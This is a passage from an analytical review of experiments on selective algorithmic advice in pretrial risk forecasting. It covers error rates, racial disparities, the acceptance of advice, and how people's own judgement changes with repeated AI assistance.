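Still, people under the learned policy must have been telling risky defendants from safe ones to some extent, because giving every defendant the same forecast could not have matched their scores under both rules. A constant forecast can do well under one rule only by doing worse under the other. To match the Learned group's linear score of 0.622, it would have to be about 15 percent, and its quadratic score would then be 0.749, well below the group's 0.781. The Update group's scores don't provide the same evidence, since a forecast of 27 percent for everyone would score slightly higher than that group under both rules (0.777 quadratic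 and 0.580 linear). The Update group's members did rank defendants better than chance, but their forecasts were far enough off in other ways to cancel the benefit.

The check also shows that the algorithm beats the constant 30 percent by only 0.021, because the five facts it uses are weak predictors of misconduct. The people who worked alone lost far more than that, largely by overestimating risk. Much of the benefit of advice may have come from lowering forecasts to a sensible level. If so, telling people that about a third of defendants commit misconduct might provide some of the same benefit without an algorithm. Any repeat of the experiment should include a group that gets only that fact.

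### Fewer false positives, more false negatives

To count errors, Noti and Chen classify a defendant as high risk if the final forecast is above 30 percent.

| Group | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Random | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Update | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Omniscient | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Compared with advising on every case, the learned policy greatly reduced false positives and increased false negatives. People who used it classified more than half of the defendants who went on to commit misconduct as low risk. This is to be expected from a policy that mostly corrects predictions that are too high.

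Out of 1,000 defendants like these, 326 would commit misconduct and 674 would not. With constant advice, people would make about 256 false positives and 136 false negatives. With the learned policy, they would make about 154 false positives and 168 false negatives, or about 102 fewer false positives and 31 more false negatives. Constant advice is better if a false negative is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false positive.

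Total errors fall from about 393 to 322, but classifying everybody as low risk would produce 326. A fairer test of whether people can tell defendants apart is the share of each kind of defendant they classify correctly, averaged across the two kinds. Guessing would score 50 percent on this test. The Learned group scored 63 percent and the Update group 60 percent, so most of the change in errors seems to be a shift towards leniency, with a small improvement in telling defendants apart.

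Nobody intended this shift. When the algorithm was closer to the truth, the labels counted it as equally helpful whether it prevented a false positive or a false negative. A court that wanted a different balance would have to build the relative weight of the two errors into the training, as TeamRules does.

### Black and white defendants

The workers saw each defendant's race, but the risk model and the advising policy did not use it. Errors were harsher on Black defendants in every experimental group and for the algorithm alone.

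| | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 45.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Learned | 31.9% | 13.2% | 49.8% | 54.8% |

The learned policy substantially reduced false positives for both races. The racial gap in false positives went from about 16 percentage points to 19, an increase that is not statistically significant. The relative gap grew more. With constant advice, a Black defendant who would commit no misconduct was about 1.5 times as likely as a white one to get a high-risk forecast; with the learned policy, he was 2.4 times as likely. The gap in false negatives shrank from about 13 points to 5, which is statistically significant. It shrank mainly because workers missed more Black defendants who went on to commit misconduct.

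Noti and Chen combine the two gaps into one number, weighting each by the share of defendants it applies to. A higher number means that the errors favor white defendants more. The number was 0.094 when people decided alone (No Advice), 0.145 with the learned policy (Learned), and slightly higher, at 0.152, with constant advice (Update). It was highest for the algorithm alone.

Some of these gaps would appear even without prejudice, because 39.9 percent of Black defendants in this sample had a recorded violation, compared with 21.3 percent of white defendants. Anyone who forecasts recorded misconduct well will put more Black defendants above the 30 percent line, including more false positives. Recorded arrests also depend on whom the police choose to arrest, so the records may exaggerate the difference in misconduct.

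In Green and Chen's earlier experiment, risk scores that were higher than people's own forecasts influenced people more when the defendant was Black (an advice influence of 0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54). Noti and Chen found the same pattern in their Update group (0.35 and 0.27), but not in the Learned or Omniscient groups. This is encouraging, but it concerns only how people use the advice, and the policy could still give advice more often for one race than the other.

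### From online workers to judges

The participants were ordinary people with no legal training, and their answers affected nobody. They spent about 20 minutes in total on 50 defendants, the instructions and the surveys. Judges have more experience but also more reason to worry about blame, and that worry seems to have mattered a lot in Kentucky.

The workers also had almost no private information. Each description gave seven facts: the five that the risk model used, plus race and gender. The workers couldn't ask why a defendant had missed court or hear from a lawyer. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the human and the algorithm overlapped almost completely. The experiment shows that a policy can limit the damage when people with little to add receive advice. It provides much less evidence about whether a policy can protect what a good judge knows, which is the main reason to want one in court.

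Judges' private information could make selective advice more valuable, because there would be more good human judgments to protect. It could also make the policy harder to train, because a judge's forecast that is far from the risk score is more likely to reflect real knowledge than a similar forecast from one of these workers.

The cases come from felony arrests between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties and include only released defendants. To protect privacy, Green and Chen also used only defendants whose displayed facts matched those of at least two others in the data. This removed the most unusual records, where one might expect a human to notice something an algorithm would miss.

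Deciding on release also involves more than forecasting misconduct. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that a score can change how people reach decisions. The abstract of *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on their joint work, reports that people became more risk-averse when they saw an algorithm's assessments. A policy that improves forecasts could therefore still lead to more detention if the advice also makes people less willing to accept a given risk.

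### Later experiments

The closest follow-ups use other tasks. Giacchetta and colleagues tested their policy, which estimates the value of advice from the facts of the case, in two studies with 545 people. Each person classified 20 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or identified the objects in 20 noisy photographs. The policy chose when to show the algorithm's advice to half of the participants, while the other half chose for themselves. Some groups could see advice on at most 6 items and others on at most 14.

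With photographs, people were right 80 percent of the time when the policy decided whether to show them the algorithm's advice and 77 percent when they decided for themselves, a small but statistically significant difference. With emails, accuracy was about the same, at 82 and 83 percent respectively. One likely reason is that people followed the policy's email advice less often than advice they had asked for. If they had always adopted the algorithm's answer when the policy showed it, they would have been right 85 percent of the time.

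These results give some support to the idea that a policy can choose when to give advice at least as well as the people it advises, who were poor judges of when to rely on an algorithm in Green and Chen's experiments. But nobody in the studies described here got advice on every item, so these studies can't confirm Noti and Chen's finding that selective advice beats constant advice. The photograph results even hint at the opposite. People who could get up to 14 pieces of advice were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who could get up to 6, which suggests that a tight limit is a bad idea when advice is usually helpful.

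Two other extensions do not address bad advice. *When not to help* (2025) models repeated decisions in which an AI can withhold its advice, and assumes that the advice is always correct. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on financial decisions with 455 people, which also used only sound advice and withheld it at random. It found tentative signs that withholding some advice made self-rated experts more accurate later on. Since the cases were chosen at random, any such benefit must come from how people react when advice is sometimes withheld.

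## Experiments on acceptance: do people follow advice more when it comes less often?

Choosing the right cases for advice achieves little if people ignore it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who saw the risk score in only some cases adopted it more than twice as often as people who saw it every time. Noti and Chen attribute at least part of this difference to a scarcity effect, in which people follow advice more when it comes less often. If they are right, showing fewer scores would have a benefit beyond any gain from choosing the right cases.

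### Acceptance in Noti and Chen's experiment

The acceptance rate covers only cases in which the person's unassisted prediction differed from the score, and it counts only people who then adopted the score exactly. Advice influence also captures partial moves:

Advice influence = (final prediction − unassisted prediction) ÷ (risk score − unassisted prediction)

Suppose a worker predicts 70 percent, sees a score of 40 percent and settles on 50 percent. The influence is (50 − 70) ÷ (40 − 70) = 0.67, meaning the worker moved two thirds of the way to the score, but this doesn't count as acceptance. If the worker had gone up to 80 percent, the influence would be −0.33, and if the worker had overshot to 30 percent, it would be 1.33. Influence can take extreme values when the prediction and the score are close. Someone who predicts 40 percent, sees 30 percent and moves to 100 percent has an influence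 of −6, the lowest value in the data. About 86 percent of the values were between 0 and 1.

| Group | Cases with advice | Acceptance rate | Advice influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 37% | 73.5% | 0.81 |
| Omniscient | 39% | 72.3% | 0.79 |
| Random | 25% | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| Update | 100% | 30.5% | 0.32 |

The acceptance rates have margins of error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The differences among the first three groups are not statistically significant, but the gap between them and the Update group is far too large to be due to chance.

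The gap looks smaller if you count adopted scores across all cases. The Learned group adopted the score in about 27 percent of them (73.5 percent of 37 percent). The Random group had a 30 percent chance of advice whenever they disagreed with the algorithm and got it in 25 percent of cases, so they must have disagreed in about five cases out of six. If the Update group disagreed equally often, they adopted the score in about 25 percent of all cases. That is nearly as often as the Learned group, though the Update group, with constant advice, also ignored the score many more times.

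### Other explanations for the gap

Noti and Chen's main evidence for a scarcity effect comes from within the Random group, where some people happened to get more advice than others. People who got more advice accepted less of it (a correlation of −0.23) and moved less towards it (−0.29). These correlations are statistically significant but weak. How often people got advice accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in acceptance and 8 percent in influence.

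Noti and Chen point out that the pattern would be strong enough to explain the Update group's low acceptance if it extended to people who get advice every time. But most people in the Random group would have received between 6 and 19 scores in 50 cases by chance, so their results are weak evidence about people who receive a score in all 50.

The correlation itself is also hard to interpret, because people in the Random group never got advice when they and the algorithm agreed. Those who disagreed with it more often therefore received more advice, and they may have been less willing to accept it for reasons other than how often it came. Some may have distrusted the algorithm's way of judging defendants, and others may have been clicking through without much thought. People who disagree often probably also disagree by more, which makes a compromise more tempting than adopting the algorithm's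 exact score.

An invented example shows that this could produce the whole correlation. Suppose half the participants disagree with the algorithm in 70 percent of cases and accept 83 percent of the advice they see, while the other half disagree in 95 percent of cases and accept 53 percent. The first half would see about 10 or 11 scores each, and the second half about 14. Even though the frequency of advice has no effect on acceptance in this example, the correlation between the two would be about −0.23 if acceptance varied as much between people as it did in the real experiment.

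The causation could also be reversed. People who accept a lot of advice may learn to predict as the algorithm does, disagree with it less, and therefore see fewer scores.

One could test for both problems using the share of each person's *disagreements* that came with advice, since only chance determined that share. This should be easy because Noti and Chen have made their data available.

In the comparison between groups, the warning shown to the Learned group that a prediction was "likely to have high error" may have encouraged people to comply. But it can't explain much of the gap, because the Random group got no such warning and was told that the cases were chosen at random, yet still accepted 68.3 percent of the advice.

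The difference in screens is a more serious problem. People in all three groups with partial advice had to either accept the algorithm's figure or edit their prediction. People in the Update group saw the figure and could change their prediction or leave it. Giving people the option to accept the exact figure could raise acceptance no matter how often advice appears. Noti and Chen acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of partial advice from the effect of how they presented it.

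### Random silences in financial decisions

The financial experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of less frequent advice, because the AI withheld sound advice at random. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

The researchers recruited 600 people online and analyzed the 455 who passed checks for bots, attention and understanding of the instructions. Each person made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had four or five options, two good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their answer. They never learned which answers were right.

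One group of 213 people got advice on all eight tasks, and the other group of 242 got it on six. The second group saw only the message "No advice available" on two randomly selected tasks between the third and the sixth. On the last two tasks, which were the same for everyone, the AI always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen. The acceptance rate is the share of these recommendations that people adopted.

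The results depended on how people saw themselves. Before the tasks, participants rated their own financial skill, and the researchers classed the top 115 as experts. (This means only that they thought they were good at finance.)

| | Advice on all eight | Advice on six | Change in points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 | −1 to +31 |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 | −14 to +3 |

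The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated from the study's published standard errors. Neither change is clearly different from zero. But the difference between them, about 20 points with a range of roughly 4 to 37, is statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted it. It also grew when they used a stricter definition of "expert", though the strictest one left only 30 people. So there is good evidence that withholding advice affects experts and others differently, and weaker evidence that it makes experts more receptive or others less so.

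This counts against a general scarcity effect, which should make everyone more receptive. Across all participants, acceptance was 64 percent in both groups. If acceptance rose in a straight line between Noti and Chen's Update and Random groups as advice became rarer, cutting advice from every case to three quarters of cases would raise acceptance by about 13 points. The average effect here was about zero, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. But the tasks were very different, and the effect might appear only when advice is given in far fewer than six cases out of eight.

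Wolczynski and colleagues also tested whether people found advice more credible when it came less often. People rated their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. Withholding advice did not significantly raise those ratings for experts or anyone else.

### Mental effort and the decline over time

The researchers' explanation is that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's opinion with their own. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how demanding it had been to understand the AI and decide when to rely on it. Among self-rated experts, the average was 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with selective advice. Among everyone else, it was 2.81 either way.

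This fits the explanation, but reduced effort seems to account for only a small part of the rise in experts' acceptance. The researchers estimate that it contributed 2.3 percentage points, with a range of 0.3 to 6.2, out of a total of about 15. After accounting for effort, they found almost no remaining effect of selective advice. But they modeled any remaining effect as the same for experts and non-experts, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other could have canceled out. People also rated the effort only at the end, and those who had already decided to ignore the AI may have remembered it as more of a nuisance.

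The timing is more informative. The next table covers only tasks in which self-rated experts first made a bad choice, so the advice could have helped them.

| Experts' acceptance | Before the first silence | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on all tasks | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Advice on six of eight | 60.6% | 67.2% |

(For people who always got advice, "before" and "afterwards" refer to the first of the two tasks that would have been silent in the other group.)

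Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. The gap of about 26 points in the last column is statistically significant, but the decline in the first row narrowly misses significance, and the table draws on only 182 answers. Still, if acceptance did fall within 15 minutes even though the advice was consistently sound, that would be a worrying sign for a tool that judges use for years. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using an AI's results in their final judgments because the results took so much effort to deal with.

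Another explanation is that experts with constant advice may have become irritated by repeated recommendations to change good answers. In the two tasks where the selective-advice group got no advice, the constant-advice group got a recommendation for one of two good options, even if they had already chosen the other. Partly as a result, people with constant advice had about three disagreements with the AI in the first six tasks, compared with one for people with selective advice.

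The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. Among experts who received constant advice, those who had disagreed with it more often were no less likely to accept it later. But there were only 55 of these experts, and the estimate is so imprecise that two extra disagreements could have reduced acceptance enough to explain the entire effect. If irritation was the cause, rarity itself would not matter, and a court could avoid the problem by not showing scores that would make no practical difference.

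### Advice that people ask for

In two studies, Giacchetta and colleagues compared automatic advice, timed by their policy, with advice that people requested. They measured adherence, the share of items with advice on which the final answer matched that advice. For photographs, the advice was a short list of possible categories, and any answer on the list counted as a match.

| | Requested advice | Automatic advice |
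|---|---|---|
| Emails (272 people) | 96% | 85% |
| Photographs (273 people) | 93% | 91% |

Only the difference for emails is statistically significant. These figures are higher than Noti and Chen's acceptance rates partly because they include people who would have given the same answer anyway.

Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value what they have chosen for themselves. This agrees with older research. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) summarizes that research as showing that people are reluctant to take advice, especially when they haven't asked for it. But people also tend to ask when they are unsure, and unsure people are more likely to follow the answer. The researchers encouraged participants to ask only when necessary by giving the most accurate a bonus and breaking ties in favor of whoever had made fewer requests. Participants allowed 14 requests made about six on average.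 So the gap may reflect which emails people asked about, as well as how they felt about asking.

The studies also randomly varied how often people saw advice. Among people who got automatic advice, some saw it on 5 of 20 emails and others on 9. Adherence was 81 percent with less advice and 89 percent with more, the opposite of a scarcity effect. For photographs, adherence was 91 percent among people who saw advice on 6 items and 92 percent among those who saw it on 14. After allowing for differences between people and items, the researchers found no significant effect of the advice limit in either study. Adherence was already around 90 percent, which left little room for an increase, and the policy also chose different items at each limit. Still, these results do not support the idea that people follow advice more when they get less of it.

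Giving advice less often didn't increase trust either. In the photograph study, people with the lower limit trusted the AI less (2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1). In the email study, the limit made no overall difference to trust, but people trusted the AI less when the policy chose for them than when they chose for themselves.

### What silence tells people

A person who gets no advice may take that as approval of their first judgment. How reasonable that is depends on the policy and on what people know about it. In Noti and Chen's Random group, the absence of advice indicated almost nothing about the first judgment, and participants had been told so in the instructions. In the Learned group, people who saw a warning when their prediction was "likely to have high error" could reasonably conclude that a prediction without a warning had no large error.

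They would have been partly right. Their unassisted predictions were at least as close to the outcome as the risk score in 79 percent of the cases without advice, compared with 62 percent of all cases. The absence of advice was therefore some evidence that a prediction compared well with the algorithm's, but not that it was right. If a judge and the algorithm both put a defendant's risk at 60 percent, showing the score would add nothing, so the policy might well withhold it even if 60 percent is far too high.

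In the other experiments, the researchers explained the AI's silence in ways that encourage people to read it as approval. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI would make recommendations only when they would be "highly valuable". Giacchetta and colleagues went further, telling participants that the AI had determined that "assistance is not required". In court, that message would come close to endorsing the judge's decision.

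There is little sign that silence made people overconfident, but none of the experiments tested this well. In the finance experiment, people with selective advice were no more confident in their first choices on the last two tasks. That measures their general confidence, though, not their confidence about a choice that had just met with silence. In the email and photograph studies, people rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. When they got no advice and answered wrongly, their ratings were lower if the policy had withheld the advice than if they had decided not to ask:

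| Confidence in wrong answers without advice | Policy gave none | Person didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, low limit | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Emails, high limit | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Photographs, low limit | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Photographs, high limit | 3.8 | 4.7 |

This is mildly reassuring, but when people don't ask, it is usually because they feel confident, so one would expect the last column to be higher. A better test would use the same cases and the same policy for everyone and vary only the message: "not required", "not available" or none.

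For a court, the safest message is probably a literal one, such as "The policy does not show a score in this type of case." Telling judges how often, in cases without advice, their forecasts are worse than the score would also help. In the Learned group, the figure would have been about one in five such cases.

### Which group judges resemble

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that selective advice should help keep professionals receptive, because professionals generally see themselves as experts. This seems plausible for experienced judges. In the study, people's opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to selective advice, but their actual accuracy did not. Selective advice should therefore help with judges who feel expert at predicting misconduct, even if they are not. Many probably do feel expert, since they rarely find out how their forecasts compare with anyone else's.

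In an experiment with 200 people, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that those who were more confident in their own planning requested an AI's advice less often and followed it less closely. If judges saw scores only on request, those who asked might therefore follow them closely, but the most confident judges, including those who are wrong, would rarely see one.

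But some magistrates who set bail are new or have no legal training. They may feel more like the participants who didn't consider themselves experts, whose acceptance fell slightly when the AI withheld advice. Withholding advice could therefore make some officials in a courthouse more receptive to it and others less.

Judges also have reasons to accept or reject advice that online workers don't have. A recommendation can protect them from blame, as it seems to have done in Kentucky, and this protection doesn't depend on how tiring the advice is to read. Higher stakes may change how people treat advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people requested AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers, and were more likely to override advice they couldn't avoid. The sums in such experiments are small, so it is unclear how far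 the result applies to decisions about someone's liberty.

### When higher acceptance does harm

Higher acceptance helps only when the advice is good. In the finance experiment the advice was always sound, so accepting it could never make an answer worse, but withholding it led to fewer good answers. In the third to sixth tasks, 91 percent of final answers were good when people always got advice, compared with 83 percent when they sometimes didn't. Any later gain in experts' receptiveness has to make up for that loss. A policy that withheld mostly bad advice wouldn't have this problem.

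Noti and Chen's experiment did include bad advice, and higher acceptance did not always go with better forecasts. The Random group had higher acceptance than the Update group but made less accurate forecasts. Under the learned policy, about 35 percent of the advice was no closer to the outcome than the person's own prediction, yet it came with the same warning about high error. If people accepted this advice as readily as the rest, they adopted a score no better than their own forecast in roughly one case in ten.

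In the email study, people who got automatic advice followed it less than people who had asked for it. They tended to be less accurate when the advice was right and more accurate when it was wrong. The advice was wrong in only 75 of 1,227 answers, too few to be sure of the gain in accuracy. When advice is that accurate, ignoring it usually does more harm than following it. Pretrial scores are much less accurate, so a judge's willingness to reject them matters more.

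A court that tracks acceptance should therefore count good and bad advice separately, as far as the outcomes are known. In the earlier example, a judge disagrees with an algorithm in 30 cases, and the algorithm is right in 18 of them. If she adopts 60 percent of the good advice and 70 percent of the bad, her overall acceptance rate is 64 percent and she gains 2.4 correct decisions. If selective advice made her adopt 75 percent of the good and all of the bad, her acceptance rate would rise to 85 percent, but her gain would fall to 1.5.

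## Learning from advice and keeping one's own judgement

A judge who sees hundreds of risk scores may start to forecast differently before she sees the next one. This could improve her forecasts. New York's judges gave the current charge too much weight, and a judge with the same habit might notice that people with serious charges and clean records get lower scores than she expects. But she might also stop asking why a defendant missed court, because the answer never changes the score. Her forecasts would then look more like the algorithm's and lose the private information that made them useful.

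An advising policy that starts from the judge's unassisted prediction works only if that prediction reflects some of her own judgement. If she only learns to reproduce the algorithm's scores, she and the algorithm will rarely disagree, even when both are wrong.

### What happened to people's own forecasts

The online workers in Noti and Chen's experiment got no feedback except the scores they saw. The table shows how often their first forecasts, made before any advice on the case, were at least as close to the outcome as the algorithm's.

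| Group | At least as accurate as the algorithm | Clear rise from first 25 cases to last 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 62.5% | Yes |
| Omniscient | 60.6% | Yes |
| Update (advice every time) | 58.0% | No |
| Random | 56.8% | No |
| No Advice | 52.5% | No |

Every group that got advice did better than the group that got none. The gap between the Learned and Update groups is statistically significant. The Update and Random groups may have learned what they could from the first few scores, for instance that very high scores were rare.

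As the Learned group's first forecasts improved, the policy gave less advice, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels. But the policy will tend to advise less whenever the percentage in the table goes up, whatever the reason, so the drop in advice isn't separate evidence of learning.

### Why the measure flatters people

The "at least as accurate" measure counts a tie with the algorithm as a success. A worker who learned to give the same forecast as the algorithm every time would score 100 percent, even if those forecasts were worse than the worker's old ones. Imitating the algorithm therefore raises the score whether or not the worker's forecasts improve.

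Copying the algorithm probably doesn't explain the Learned group's lead, though. The Update group's forecasts became the most like the algorithm's overall, but that group did worse on this measure.

A general shift towards lower forecasts is a more plausible explanation. Someone who always forecast zero would be closer to the outcome than the algorithm for every defendant who committed no misconduct. They would score 67.4 percent, higher than any group in the table.

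Less extreme forecasts benefit too. When the true risk and the algorithm's forecast are both 30 percent, forecasts of 50 and 10 percent are equally good under the quadratic rule, but the forecast of 50 beats the algorithm 30 percent of the time and the forecast of 10 beats it 70 percent of the time. A worker who moved from 50 to 10 would seem to have learned a great deal but would not be forecasting any better. The learned policy probably corrected high forecasts much more than low ones, so workers could easily have learned from it to lower their forecasts in this way.

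The improvement was weaker when measured against real outcomes. The first forecasts of the Learned and Omniscient groups scored better than those of the No Advice group under both the linear and quadratic rules. Some of this improvement was real, since the quadratic rule doesn't reward a forecast merely for being low. But only the Omniscient group improved steadily under both rules during the experiment.

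No court could copy that group's policy, which used the defendant's actual outcome to decide whether to give advice. A worker who said 70 percent and then saw a score of 40 could therefore have inferred that the defendant had committed no misconduct. Noti and Chen suggest that the other groups learned less about outcomes because the algorithm's forecasts are imperfect feedback, and because 50 cases may be too few.

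Some of the difference between groups could also come from effort. People with constant advice could always revise after seeing the score, so they had less reason to think hard about their first forecast. In the Learned group, the first forecast was final in 63 percent of cases and determined part of the worker's pay. More careful first forecasts would be a benefit of selective advice, but they wouldn't show that people had gained a skill.

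### Zero-risk forecasts

To measure imitation, Noti and Chen used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often people and the algorithm gave each possible forecast. It is 0 if they used every value equally often, and it grows as their habits differ. One common version is

KL divergence = Σ *q*(*x*) × ln(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

where *q*(*x*) is the share of the algorithm's forecasts equal to *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the share of the person's. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 20 percent for half the defendants and 40 percent for the other half, while a person says 20 percent for a tenth of them and 40 percent for everyone else. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51.

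| Group | Cases with advice | KL divergence from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 0% | 0.92 |
| Random | 25% | 0.52 |
| Learned | 37% | 0.47 |
| Omniscient | 39% | 0.41 |
| Update | 100% | 0.32 |

The more often a group saw the score, the more its first forecasts resembled the algorithm's. The learned policy seems to have limited imitation mainly by showing the score less often, since the Random group saw it even less often and imitated the algorithm slightly less.

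The KL divergence has limits as a measure of lost judgment. It ignores which defendant gets which forecast, so a person who gave the right mix of forecasts to the wrong defendants would have a divergence of 0. Some imitation also helped these workers, because those without advice overestimated risk and had the worst scores.

Forecasts of zero risk give more specific evidence of a lost strength. The algorithm never made one, but people without advice did so in 10.5 percent of cases, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. With constant advice, the share fell to about 2 percent. Under the learned policy it was 11 percent, and those forecasts were again more accurate than the group's average. Noti and Chen conclude that people learned from constant advice to give up something they did well, and that selective advice let them keep it.

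The above-average accuracy of zero forecasts is suggestive, but it doesn't show that zero was the best of the eleven possible answers. People may say zero mostly about easy cases. Suppose someone forecasts zero risk for a group of defendants, and 15 percent of them commit misconduct. Those forecasts would have an average quadratic score of 0.85, far above the No Advice group's overall 0.719, but forecasts of 10 percent would have averaged 0.87. Under the quadratic rule, zero scores better on average than 10 percent only if the true risk is below 5 percent.

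The better test is to compare people with the algorithm on those same cases. When Noti and Chen did this, neither was clearly better, and the result depended on the scoring rule. So people who stopped saying zero gave up a habit that the algorithm didn't share, but it is unclear whether that habit was a strength.

The learned policy may also have preserved the habit only because it rarely corrected low forecasts, in which case it would have preserved it even if zero had been a bad answer. The workers saw only seven facts about each defendant, so the result can't show whether a judge would keep using what she learns from a lawyer or the defendant.

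### When teaching is worth the early mistakes

Hiding a score from a judge who would misuse it improves her decisions now, but she may then never learn to use it. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) study this kind of trade-off mathematically. In their model, an algorithm chooses which facts a person considers, and the person makes the prediction. Their main example is an algorithm that picks which tests a doctor runs, but they also mention one that picks which parts of a defendant's record a judge examines.

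The outcome in the model is a weighted sum of independent facts, all measured on the same scale. The algorithm can show the person a fact or hide it. Let *a* be the fact's true weight and *h* the weight the person gives it. Hiding the fact adds *a*² to the person's expected squared error, and showing it adds (*a* − *h*)². For a single decision, showing a fact with a positive true weight therefore reduces the error if *h* is between 0 and 2*a*, but increases it if the person gives the fact more than twice its true weight.

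In their example, a doctor has three possible tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so much that showing it makes the prediction worse. For one patient, it is best to show only tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925. Showing all three gives a total error of 0.2525.

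Now suppose the doctor sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns test 1's true weight.

| Patients so far | Total error, all three tests | Total error, tests 2 and 3 |
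|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 |
| 2 | 0.2525 | 0.1825 |
| 3 | 0.2525 | 0.2725 |

Teaching is the better choice from the third patient onwards. If the doctor learned more slowly, so that each use of a test closed only a tenth of the gap between the doctor's weight and the true one, the same formulas imply that teaching would not be the better choice until the 14th patient.

Noti and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The algorithm should choose more informative facts when the designer cares more about future decisions, and always the most informative ones if the designer is patient enough. It should also choose more informative facts for people who learn faster. In the example, suppose the designer gives each patient a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. Teaching the fast learner is worthwhile if that fraction is above 0.64, and teaching the slow learner if it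 is above about 0.90. The fraction can also stand for the chance that there will be another patient, so teaching makes less sense for someone who is about to leave the job.

They also prove that, in this model, there is always a best plan that shows the same set of facts every time, so there is no need to start with easy facts and add harder ones later.

In the main version of the model, the algorithm has access to the true weights, the person's weights and how quickly the person learns. Moderate errors in the weights do limited damage, because choosing the wrong fact matters little when two facts are almost equally useful. A more serious limitation for pretrial decisions is that people in the model always get closer to the truth with practice and can't end up imitating a bad algorithm. Real judges, however, may hear about misconduct only much later, if at all.

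The model also selects facts, not cases, so it doesn't show that a court should hide the score in some cases. If anything, it points to a weakness in the value rule, which shows a score only where it improves the judge's decisions now. In cases where she would use the score badly at first but well after some practice, she doesn't get that practice under the rule.

### Skill after the advice stops

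The clearest way to test whether people have learned from advice is to take it away. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" as the difference in results between people who previously had advice and people who never did, measured when neither group gets any. It is positive if people learned from the advice and negative if they came to depend on it. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behavior changes with repeated use. Noti and Chen's experiment doesn't measure the skilling effect, because the workers who got advice could expect more of it until the end.

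People can learn from an AI's advice and imitate its errors at the same time. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed several experiments, including one in which medical trainees got advice from an AI with a systematic bias. When the trainees later worked alone, they repeated the bias, but they were also slightly more accurate on the kind of case the AI had got right. A single accuracy figure would not have shown both effects. In another experiment, people's later accuracy depended on how the AI had helped them, but those who did better may only have become more willing to give a particular answer, not better at telling cases apart. The shift to lower forecasts among Noti and Chen's workers would be a similar problem.

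People who always have help with a task can do worse at it once the help is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57 percent of these problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74 percent.

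That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass this check by copying. In a second experiment, 585 people took a test before the chatbot appeared. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant, with chatbot users solving 71 percent of the problems and people who had worked alone solving 77 percent. The loss was concentrated among the 61 percent of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss.

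*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to intermittent advice. In the study, 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could ask an AI to reveal part of the solution. Each request lowered the person's score by 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no AI. People made about twice as many requests when the penalty was smaller (6.7 on average, compared with 3.3), though the evidence for that difference is weak.

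| Group | Time per puzzle after the AI was gone |
|---|---|
| Cheap help | 112 seconds |
| Expensive help | 87 seconds |
| No AI | 92 seconds |

All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but people who had cheap help earlier were significantly slower. This fits the idea that occasional help does less harm than frequent help. However, people decided when to ask, and the help was always correct.

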